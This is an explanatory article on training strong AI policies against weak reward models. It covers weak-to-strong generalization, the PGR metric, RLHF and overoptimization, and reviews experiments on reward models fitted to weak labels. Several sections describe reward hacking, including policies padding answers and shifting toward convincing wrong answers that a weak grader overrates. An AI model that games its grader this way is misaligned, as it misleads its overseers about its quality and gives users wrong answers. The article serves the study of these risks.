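# Strong Policies Trained Against Weak Reward Models

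## What weak-to-strong training and reward models are

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model on the judgments of a less capable model or person. The phrase comes from work on large language models, which first learn to continue text from enormous collections of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples so that it does a particular job. In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor labels those examples and gets some of the answers wrong, because the supervisor is worse at the job than the model could be. The model that learns from the labels is called the strong student.

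Researchers study this arrangement because they worry about the limits of human supervision. Developers steer chatbots largely by having people rate answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the OpenAI paper that founded this line of research, examines what happens when they can't. Its example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reader could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, and so could not reliably reward the assistant for getting it right.

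OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary of the paper, describes a test of whether small models can supervise large ones. The researchers had no superhuman model to study, so a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the superhuman system. They know the correct answers, so they can measure how well the large model does.

Weak-to-strong generalization is when a strong student model ends up better than the weak supervisor that labeled its training data. Training pushes the student to give the supervisor's answers, but Burns and colleagues hoped it could do better because a large pretrained model may already have most of the ability a task needs. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the instructions. The supervisor then only needs to show the model which task to do, and flawed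 labels might be enough for that. The generalization is benign if the student learns what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's errors.

### The weak-to-strong experiment and its score

The experiment needs a task with known correct answers. The tasks Burns and colleagues used included 22 public sets of language questions. They turned these into yes-or-no problems by making each candidate answer to a multiple-choice question a separate example labeled "correct" or "incorrect". The procedure then has three steps.

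1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model becomes the weak supervisor. It is competent but makes mistakes, as a human supervisor would.
2. Run the small model on new examples and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student, and it never trains on a correct label for the task.

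The examples in step 2 have to be new, because the small model may have memorized the answers to those it trained on. For the language tasks, the researchers therefore split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept examples about the same question or passage in the same half. The weak labels were probabilities, so the student could learn from a 0.8 probability that a statement is correct, not just from a yes or no. In the chess task, the supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then supplied its best first move for each of another 50,000.

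The supervisors and students came from one family of OpenAI models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The team could therefore pair a student with a supervisor slightly weaker than itself or with one far weaker.

A student's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, since a poor result could come from the weak labels or from a task that is too hard for the large model. So the researchers also fine-tune the same large model on correct labels and call its accuracy the strong ceiling. The ceiling is only for measurement, because the experiment imitates a future situation in which nobody has the correct labels.

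With three accuracies in hand, the researchers compute the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70%, and the same large model trained on correct labels 80%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 available points, so PGR is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, as it must be if it gives the supervisor's answer to every test question. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor.

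PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A supervisor at 78%, a student at 79% and a ceiling at 80% also give 0.5, although the student gained only one point and a little noise in the test could change the score a lot. PGR is therefore best read alongside the underlying accuracies and the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 50% on these balanced yes-or-no tasks. PGR also doesn't show which questions the student gets wrong, so a student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes can have the same score as one that makes different mistakes.

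The measure is still used, with newer models than the ones it was made for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used it in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, with a chat model of about 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the weak teacher and a pretrained model of about 4 billion as the strong student.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the experiment above, the student learns from labels that were fixed before training began. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model produces an output and receives a number for it, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For a chatbot, the policy takes in a prompt and writes an answer.

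A video game comes with a score that can serve as reward, but most things people want from a machine have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is meant to clean a table. An engineer could write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that roughly captures a clean table, but the robot might well satisfy the formula without doing what the engineer wanted. A person could judge each attempt instead, but reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, which is too much for people to watch.

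Their solution was to train a second model on a modest number of human judgments and have it do the grading. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred. A neural network learned to give higher scores to the kind of clip people picked, and the policy trained on those scores. Such a network is called a reward model.

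The same method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard way to train chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several model answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to get higher scores from the reward model. They used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each step.

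The first of these stages used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000, and the reinforcement learning 31,000. The reinforcement learning prompts came without any human labels. No person looks at the policy's answers during that stage before they are rewarded, so the policy can learn what people like only through the reward model. Developers can collect fresh rankings of the newest policy's answers and fit a new reward model to them. Ouyang and colleagues say this process can be repeated indefinitely, though most of their comparisons came from models that had only learned to imitate.

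People supply choices between answers, while the policy needs a score for a single answer. The step from one to the other is a small piece of mathematics. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarize posts from the website Reddit, used the usual form of it. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two summaries, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is

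P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win. During training, the model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If A leads by one point, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if they chose B, so training moves the scores toward people's ranking of the answers.

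Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, which is why Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself. The reward model predicts only that an answer scoring 2.0 should win against one scoring 1.0, based on the comparisons it was trained on.

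Those comparisons contain errors. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater chooses at random, since people sometimes slip even on easy pairs. Random slips largely cancel out with enough data, but when most raters err in the same direction, the reward model learns the error as if it were a preference.

### Proxy reward, true reward and the pressure on a score

The proxy reward is the score the grader gives during training. It stands in for the true reward, the quality the developers care about, such as whether a summary is accurate and useful. The grader is often a reward model, but it can also be an AI judge, a checking program or a person, and their scores are proxies too.

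For most tasks nobody can measure the true reward directly, which makes it hard to study how far a reward model's score diverges from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one fixed reward model in place of human raters and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices and could look up the gold score of any answer.

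Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns proxy reward through behavior that fails the intended goal. For example, if raters slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model learns this preference, and a policy that pads every answer with empty sentences scores higher while serving its readers worse. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward has stalled or begun to fall.

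Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. For each answer the trained policy writes, they divide the probability it now gives that answer by the probability the starting model gave it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy writes answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written.

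Many developers put this quantity into the reward itself. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for an answer is

reward = r − β × log(p ÷ q)

where r is the reward model's score, p the trained policy's probability for the answer, q the starting model's probability, and β a number that sets how much the change should cost. If training has made some answer eight times as likely as before, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.21 points. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term. It discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model learned to give scores.

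Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against a proxy, but without training the policy. It draws n answers to a prompt from the model and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimization for a high score. Gao and colleagues give the resulting KL divergence from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and zero for n = 1.

### Where the founding paper stopped

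One of the tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* was reward modeling. Burns and colleagues trained a small reward model, the weak teacher, on half of a private set of human comparisons, the kind that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. They had it label the other half with the probability that one answer beats the other, and fine-tuned a large, strong reward model on those labels. In ordinary RLHF, the next step would be to train a policy against the strong model.

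The researchers wrote that they "do not study the RL step" and assumed for their purposes that the goal was an accurate reward model, meaning one that agrees with people on which of two answers is better. They listed as future work testing whether a strong reward model that learns well from weak labels can then be optimized with reinforcement learning. In an appendix, they wrote that the ability weak supervision draws out of a large model would ideally be robust enough to turn into a reward model and "safely optimize", and they left it to later work to find out whether that is feasible.

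Published work describes two ways for weak judgments to reach a policy. A developer can fit a strong reward model to weak labels and train the policy against it, which the founding paper proposed as future work, or let the weak model grade the policy directly. Size alone does not determine how capable the grader is compared with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model and a policy of the same size, while the InstructGPT project trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters and policies of up to 175 billion. In both projects, people made the comparisons used to train the reward model, and their judgment limited it in a way its parameter count does not show.

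## Fitting a weak judge's labels compared with searching for its approval

Label fitting and reinforcement learning can both use a weak judge, but they differ in who picks the examples: researchers pick them in advance for label fitting, while in reinforcement learning the policy writes its own. Written out, the two goals are:

- Label fitting: minimize the average of loss(student's prediction for x, judge's label for x) over a fixed set of examples x.
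- Reward search: maximize the average of score(y) over the answers y that the policy itself writes.

Label fitting trains the student on a fixed set of examples, while reward search also changes the examples as the policy changes. Under reward search, the average score can therefore rise because the answers improved or because the policy now writes more of the answers that the judge overrates.

If 1% of a judge's fixed labels are wrong, 1% are still wrong at the end of training, and they do damage only if the student learns to copy the mistakes behind them. Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of these mistakes. But even a student that copied all of them would match the judge's accuracy on similar questions.

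In reward search, an error in the reward model does no harm until the policy writes an answer that triggers it. That answer then gets a high score, and training makes the policy write more like it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, describes this as a change of distribution. The reward model learns from one set of answers, but the optimized policy may produce answers that were rare or absent in that set. Accurate predictions on the original answers don't guarantee accurate predictions on the new ones.

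### A worked example with a 99% accurate grader

Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and rejects every plainly wrong one, but also accepts wrong answers that look convincing. On an easy task, the policy starts out giving 50% correct answers, 49% plainly wrong ones and 1% convincing wrong ones. The grader misjudges only the convincing wrong answers, so it is 99% accurate. It accepts 51 of every 100 answers, and one of those 51 (about 2%) is wrong.

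On a hard task, the same policy gives 1% correct answers, 98% plainly wrong ones and 1% convincing wrong ones. The grader is still 99% accurate, but it now accepts only two answers in every 100, and half of those are wrong because correct answers have become as rare as the convincing wrong ones.

So far the grader has only filtered the starting policy's answers. Reinforcement learning also changes how likely each answer is. When the reward includes the KL penalty with strength β, the best possible policy has a simple form. At the optimum, the score minus the penalty must be equal for all answers, since otherwise the policy could gain by moving probability from one answer to another. It follows that

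new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(λ × score), with λ = 1/β

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this tilting the starting distribution. A larger λ weakens the penalty, putting more weight on the score.

Now suppose the grader scores correct answers 0.90, convincing wrong ones 0.95 and plainly wrong ones 0.10. With λ at 100, the 0.05 difference multiplies the weight of convincing wrong answers relative to correct ones by exp(5), or about 148. On the hard task, correct and convincing wrong answers start out equally common, so over 99% of the new output is wrong. On the easy task, correct answers start out 50 times as common as convincing wrong ones, and about 75% of the new output is wrong.

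| λ | Average score, easy task | Correct answers, easy task | Correct answers, hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.51 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 97% | 37% |
| 50 | 0.91 | 80% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 25% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

A little optimization against this grader removes the plainly wrong answers, raising the policy's accuracy on the easy task from 50% to 97%. After that, the policy can raise its score only by replacing correct answers with convincing wrong ones, so its average score keeps rising slowly while its accuracy falls. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value.

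The outcome depends on how the scores of correct answers and convincing wrong ones compare. If correct answers scored 0.95 and convincing wrong ones 0.90, a larger λ would remove the wrong answers too. If they scored the same, the output would settle at 2% wrong on the easy task and 50% on the hard one, however large λ became. The grader's accuracy is 99% in all these cases, so a developer can't use it to determine which one applies.

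In label fitting, a developer might have the same grader label 10,000 of the starting policy's answers and train a strong classifier on the labels. About 100 labels would be wrong on either task. The classifier would be 99% accurate on similar answers if it copied all the errors and 100% accurate if it copied none.

The example treats the policy as choosing from three kinds of answer in fixed supply, but a real model that earns reward for sound reasoning on one question may reason better on the next, which would increase the supply of correct answers. Real training also only approximates the formula because, as Khalaf and colleagues point out, computing the tilted probabilities exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation of a text. The example therefore shows which way the reward pushes the policy, but a real training run may stop well short of the worst results in the table.

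### Two routes from weak judgments to a policy

A policy can be trained against a strong reward model fitted to weak labels (the reward-model route) or directly against the weak grader (the direct route). Benign generalization means something different in each, though people often discuss the two together.

When a reward model is trained on a weak supervisor's labels, the weakness is all in the labels. The reward model can be as large and capable as the policy, and the supervisor never judges the answers that the policy writes later. Any benign generalization happens while the reward model is fitting the labels. It survives only if the reward model still scores answers by what the supervisor meant once the policy's answers no longer resemble the labeled ones. A fair test would train three policies by the same amount: one against a weak reward model, one against a strong reward model trained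 on weak labels, and one against a strong reward model trained on correct labels. It would then compare their true rewards.

A policy trained against a reward model with a good PGR can still give mostly wrong answers, as the worked example shows. Suppose the strong reward model learns to give low scores to nine out of ten convincing wrong answers but still gives 0.95 to the tenth. Its accuracy on the starting policy's answers is 99.9%, against 99% for the weak grader and 100% for a perfect one, so its PGR is 0.9. If a policy is trained against it with λ at 100, about 23% of the output on the easy task is wrong, which is still much better than the 75% with the weak grader. On the hard task about 94% is wrong, down from 99%. With λ at 200, about 98% is wrong even on the easy task.

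Burns and colleagues were aware of this gap. One of the listed assumptions behind their alignment plan was that either a small amount of optimization against the learned concept would be enough, or researchers could make the concept robust to more optimization. They also described a fallback in which nobody optimizes against the strong model, and people instead consult it by hand as an "oracle" and use its answers to work toward something more robust.

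Training a policy directly against a weak grader skips the stage of fitting a strong model to the grader's labels, where the strong model could avoid learning the grader's errors. Any benign generalization therefore has to happen in the policy itself. On the easy task, for example, correct answers initially outnumber incorrect ones 50 to 1 among those the grader accepts. Most of the reward therefore goes to sound work, and the policy might learn to work soundly even where it could fool the grader. This generalization survives if true reward keeps rising as further training raises the weak grader's score.

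On this route, the useful comparisons are with the policy's performance before training and with the same policy trained on correct rewards. Beating the grader is not enough, because a more capable policy may have been better than the grader at the task before training began.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained policies directly on noisy rewards and found that models with strong pretraining in the subject could still improve, while others memorized the training answers. The grader checked answers against a key that was wrong for some of the questions. Those errors were specific to individual questions, whereas a policy can learn a grader's general preference for a certain style of wrong answer once and use it on every question.

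Results on one route are therefore weak evidence about the other. If a strong reward model stays reliable when a policy is optimized against it, its weak teacher might still have been unreliable under the same optimization. Similarly, a policy's improvement under a weak grader isn't enough to predict what a strong reward model would have learned from that grader's labels.

### Methods between the two poles

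Several common methods fall between fitting fixed labels and full reinforcement learning. One way to order them is by the source of the answers the judge scores: a fixed dataset, the starting policy, or the model in training.

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method close to label fitting. It first aligns a weak model, for example by reinforcement learning, and compares the model's probability for each answer in a fixed dataset before and after. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities acts as a score, which is high for answers that alignment made more likely. The method then trains a strong model until its own probabilities have shifted in proportion. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of 20 to 30 units in length, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the shifts of a 1.5-billion-parameter one did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter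 model trained by reinforcement learning. Its summary lengths were distributed differently from the weak model's, so it wasn't simply copying. The strong model never searches for high scores itself, but it learns the results of the weak model's search, including any flaws.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses fixed data, namely pairs of answers with a label for which is better, but it turns them straight into a policy. It relies on the tilting formula read backwards. If the best policy is the starting policy tilted by the score, then the score can be recovered from the policy:

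score(y) = β × log(new probability of y ÷ starting probability of y) + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. A developer can put these implied scores into the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A to B, which gives a loss to minimize on the fixed pairs. This requires no separate reward model and no scoring of new answers.

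Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct alignment leads to overoptimization even though it looks like ordinary label fitting. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven settings of β, which controls the penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-4, a more capable model than any of the policies, judged the results. As the policies moved further from where they started, quality rose and then fell. With the weakest penalties, it peaked after about a quarter of the data.

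Their explanation is that the pairs don't constrain the policy enough. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with one vote for the first over the second, one vote for the second over the first, and no data on the third. The loss depends only on the balance between the first two, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between them fits the data as well as one that gives nearly all of it to the third and splits the rest evenly. DPO can therefore move probability onto answers that no judge has seen, even though it doesn't search for them.

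Best-of-n sampling does put new answers in front of the judge, but they all come from the starting policy, which limits how far an error can spread. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that the method multiplies an answer's probability by n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. F is at most 1, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely. In the worked example, where 1% of answers are convincing and wrong, best-of-4 returns one of them about 4% of the time, best-of-16 about 15% and best-of-100 about 63%. A softer version draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so a developer can reduce the optimization pressure by lowering λ without changing n.

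Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) ran into this limit in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a verifier to judge whether solutions to school math problems were correct, using labels based on whether each solution reached the right final answer. The verifier and the model writing the solutions both had 6 billion parameters. Results improved as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then began to decline, which the researchers attributed to solutions that fool the verifier. The late peak suggests such solutions were much rarer than the 1% in the worked example, where 400 draws would include a convincing wrong answer 98% of the time. A large solver with a small verifier also did much better than a small solver with a large verifier, so a grader smaller than the policy can still be useful for this kind of selection.

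In distillation on the student's own samples, the strong student writes the text, the weak teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher responds to the current student's answers throughout training, as a grader does in reinforcement learning. But the student learns to match the teacher rather than maximize a score. If it gives an answer more often than the teacher would, training makes that answer less likely, so the teacher's flaws don't become more common in the student than in the teacher. The drawback is that a perfect match would make the strong student a copy of the weak teacher.

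Full reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. In their reinforcement learning runs with no penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. For best-of-n, it grows roughly with log n. An answer that starts at one in a million can reach at most 16 in a million under best-of-16. But if the policy writes that answer once in training and each update then doubles its probability, ten updates make it about a thousand times as likely.

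| Method | Whose answers the judge scores | How far an overrated answer can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting fixed labels | A fixed dataset's | Only as far as the student copies the error |
| Matching a weak model's shift | A fixed dataset's | Roughly in proportion to the weak model's own shift |
| DPO on fixed pairs | A fixed dataset's | No fixed limit; unseen answers can gain too |
| Best-of-n | The starting policy's | At most n times its starting probability |
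| Distillation on own samples | The current student's | Up to the teacher's own rate |
| Reinforcement learning | The current policy's | No fixed limit; the penalty β slows it |

The table does not list the methods in order of risk. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared online methods, which sample from the policy during training, with offline methods such as DPO, which use fixed data. The online methods performed clearly better, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained the gap. Policies trained offline became good at picking the better of two answers but worse at writing answers, while policies trained online showed the opposite pattern.

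*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers a hypothesis about the cause. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy may work poorly when training computes it only on old answers. An online method scores each new kind of answer as the policy begins to write it, but with a weak grader, that score helps only where the grader can tell that the answer is wrong.

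## Experiments that train strong reward models on weak labels

Most experiments on the reward-model route fit a strong reward model to weak labels and measure how often it picks the reply that people preferred. They don't test what happens when a policy trains against it. The student is always more capable than its teacher in these experiments.

### OpenAI's 2023 result

Each example in the reward-modeling task contained a conversation between a user and an assistant, two candidate replies to the user's last message, and a record of which reply a human labeler preferred. Burns and colleagues turned pretrained models from the GPT-4 family into reward models by replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. They then trained the students on one pass through the weakly labeled half of the data.

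The students outperformed their supervisors only slightly. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. On language questions, the same method achieved a PGR above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students.

This result matters more for reinforcement learning than the better results do, because developers train policies against reward models. It is also hard to check, because outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private comparisons and can only run similar experiments on public data.

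### Attempts to raise the score

Bootstrapping replaces one large step between supervisor and student with several small ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the supervisor and the student, and PGR improved, especially for the largest students. On preference data, their preliminary experiments showed no improvement.

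They explained the difference by how PGR varied with the gap between supervisor and student. On chess, PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so several small steps lost less than one big step. On preferences, PGR was low even for small gaps, so smaller steps didn't help.

Unsupervised fine-tuning worked better. Before the student saw any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the comparison data. They included the replies that people had ranked worst but left out which replies people preferred. They aimed to make the qualities of assistant replies more prominent inside the model, much as a language model trained on online reviews develops a clear internal representation of whether a review is positive.

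This extra step also improved the ceiling models, which were trained on human labels, so the researchers applied it to them before comparing. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the replies themselves, since people or stronger models had written some of them. The student may have learned what a good reply looks like even without seeing the labels.

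Adding early stopping gave the highest PGR. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's agreement with people often rose at first, then fell well before the end of the single pass through the data, as it overfitted to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues checked the students against human labels throughout training and kept the best version of each. Early stopping alone added about 5 points of PGR. Together with unsupervised fine-tuning, it brought PGR to about 30% to 40%, close to the results on language questions and chess.

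No developer could use that method in the situation the experiment imitates, because choosing when to stop requires the correct labels, and a developer who had those could train on them instead. The figure is also slightly too high, as the researchers note, because choosing the best of many noisy measurements tends to pick ones that noise has raised.

A legitimate version of early stopping would stop when the student's agreement with held-out weak labels peaks. On language questions, this gained about 5 points over training to the end, compared with 15 points for stopping by correct labels. For preferences, the relevant figure is therefore the roughly 20% to 30% from unsupervised fine-tuning alone.

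### Possible reasons for the poor result

Burns and colleagues listed the contrast between language questions and preferences as an open problem. One possible reason for the contrast is that preferences are less salient to a pretrained model than facts, meaning the model has no clear internal representation of them for weak labels to draw out. A model that has read a lot of science can probably tell whether a simple scientific claim is true, but ordinary text seldom spells out the mixture of accuracy, usefulness and tone that determines which chat reply a labeler will prefer. The gain from unsupervised fine-tuning supports this explanation, but not conclusively, because the replies may have leaked information.

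Noise in the human labels is another candidate. People disagree about which reply is better, so no model can match their choices perfectly, and the ceiling is lower than it would be on factual questions. But random noise in the test labels can't lower PGR. If a fraction e of the test labels is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e) × a

Randomly flipped test labels shrink all three accuracies in the PGR formula toward 50% by the same factor, which cancels out and leaves PGR unchanged. For example, with 20% of labels flipped, true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% are measured as 56%, 62% and 68%, and PGR is 0.5 in both cases. The noise only makes PGR harder to measure, because the gap between the lowest and highest accuracies narrows from 20 points to 12.

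Suppose the labelers share a taste, such as a slight preference for a certain layout. The ceiling model learns this preference from human labels, while the student learns only as much of it as the weak supervisor passes on. This lowers PGR, but part of what the student fails to recover is a preference that the developer may not want in the reward model.

The third possible explanation is that the supervisor and the student make correlated errors. If both rate the same bad replies highly, the student can't correct the supervisor's labels on them. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means they had copied some of the errors. But this was also true on language questions, where PGR was much higher. Early stopping based on correct labels also helped less on preferences (5 points) than on language questions (15 points), so errors that students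 pick up late in training don't explain the difference. Errors shared with the supervisor from the start might explain it, but the paper has no test that distinguishes them from low salience.

### Mixed results on open models

Two later projects trained reward models on weak labels using public models and data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues got results much like OpenAI's in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the Anthropic project mentioned earlier. They used a teacher of about 0.5 billion parameters, a student of about 4 billion, and training data from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human preferences between chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, including plain training on the weak labels, and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

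Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used two pairs of models on six datasets. In one pair, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion, and in the other, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion taught one with 8 billion. Three of the datasets concern the helpfulness of replies, and three their harmlessness. The researchers split each dataset between teacher and student, as OpenAI had done.

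The PGR figures vary widely. With plain training on weak labels, they ranged from 32% to 146% for the Llama students and from −89% to about 1,000% for the Qwen students. The extreme values come from tiny gaps between teacher and ceiling. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safer and less safe replies, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. The student gained 0.82 points, about ten times the gap, while the typical variation between training runs was around half a point. The accuracies are more informative. Students given plain training beat their teachers in nine of the twelve cases, and the average gain across all twelve was 1.2 points.

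HelpSteer3 had the widest gaps for both pairs of models, 5.3 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen, so PGR is more meaningful there. PGR was 32% for Llama and −88% for Qwen, whose student did worse than its teacher. Together with the 0.23 from Wen and colleagues, these results suggest that OpenAI's low score wasn't specific to its private data.

On some other datasets, however, the Llama students recovered nearly the whole gap. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, for instance, the student reached 72.6%, matching the ceiling. Both Llama models had already gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to behave as an assistant, whereas OpenAI's students had only been pretrained. The Llama models may therefore have learned a good deal about people's preferences before the experiment began. That would fit the salience explanation, but neither project compared students with and without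 instruction tuning.

Methods that work on language questions don't necessarily help with preferences. Burns and colleagues introduced a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for keeping its confident predictions when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. When Le and colleagues applied it to preferences, students averaged 1.6 points below the ceiling, compared with 1.0 for plain training.

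Another option is to use the teacher's confidence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, fine-tune a weak model on a small set of human comparisons, have it label more pairs, and use its confidence in each label when aligning the strong model. The founding paper tested a cruder version that kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the teacher was most confident in. On language questions and chess, this helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%.

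### Students tested on a different dataset

A reward model that does well on new pairs from its training dataset may have learned patterns specific to that dataset. Le and colleagues therefore tested each student on the two other datasets in its group, helpful or harmless, without training on any examples from them. The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred replies average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Humans graded the replies in HelpSteer3, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings.

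The table gives the accuracies of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. Guessing would score 50%.

| Llama model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Student, plain training | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Student, anchored training | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
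| Strong model, correct labels from the test dataset | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

The plain student fell from 75.7% on HelpSteer3 to 54.4% on Anthropic's data. Weak labels were only part of the problem, since the same model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels reached just 61.0% on Anthropic's data. Across all 24 transfers, plain students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. According to Le and colleagues, about 5.2 points of this gap remain even when the training labels are correct, and the weak labels add about 1.2.

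The student's lead over its teacher transferred better than the paper's title suggests. In the accuracies Le and colleagues report, plain students matched or beat their teachers in 23 of the 24 transfers, by an average of 2.4 points, twice the average lead on the training datasets. But a student can beat a weak teacher on an unfamiliar dataset and still not be much use as a grader, as when a student scored 54.4% and its teacher 53.0%.

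Le and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the student's representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each piece of text. In their account, pretraining gives the strong model representations that are useful for judging replies in general, and fine-tuning on weak labels from one dataset bends them toward features that matter only there. Their remedy, which they call representation anchoring, adds a penalty for moving too far:

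loss = preference loss + λ × distance from the original representations

The preference loss measures how far the student's predictions are from the weak labels. The distance is the average squared difference between the student's last-layer representations of a reply and those of a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. A larger λ penalizes this distance more heavily. The frozen copy is needed only during training, which took about 14% longer in a typical run.

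Anchoring raised the Llama student's accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as the model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels. Averaged over the 24 transfers, it reduced the shortfall from 6.4 points to 5.5, and the part due to weak labels from about 1.2 points to 0.2. The remaining 5.2 points come from the change of dataset, and anchoring could do little to reduce them. It also failed in some cases, such as the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, which scored 56.8% on Anthropic's data with anchoring, while its teacher and the plain student both scored 59.4%.

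Some evidence also supports the explanation. The anchored models' representations generally moved less. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each Llama student's frozen representations, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic's data, accuracy was 60.0% with the anchored student's representations and 55.1% with the plain student's, so the anchored ones held more usable information about preferences.

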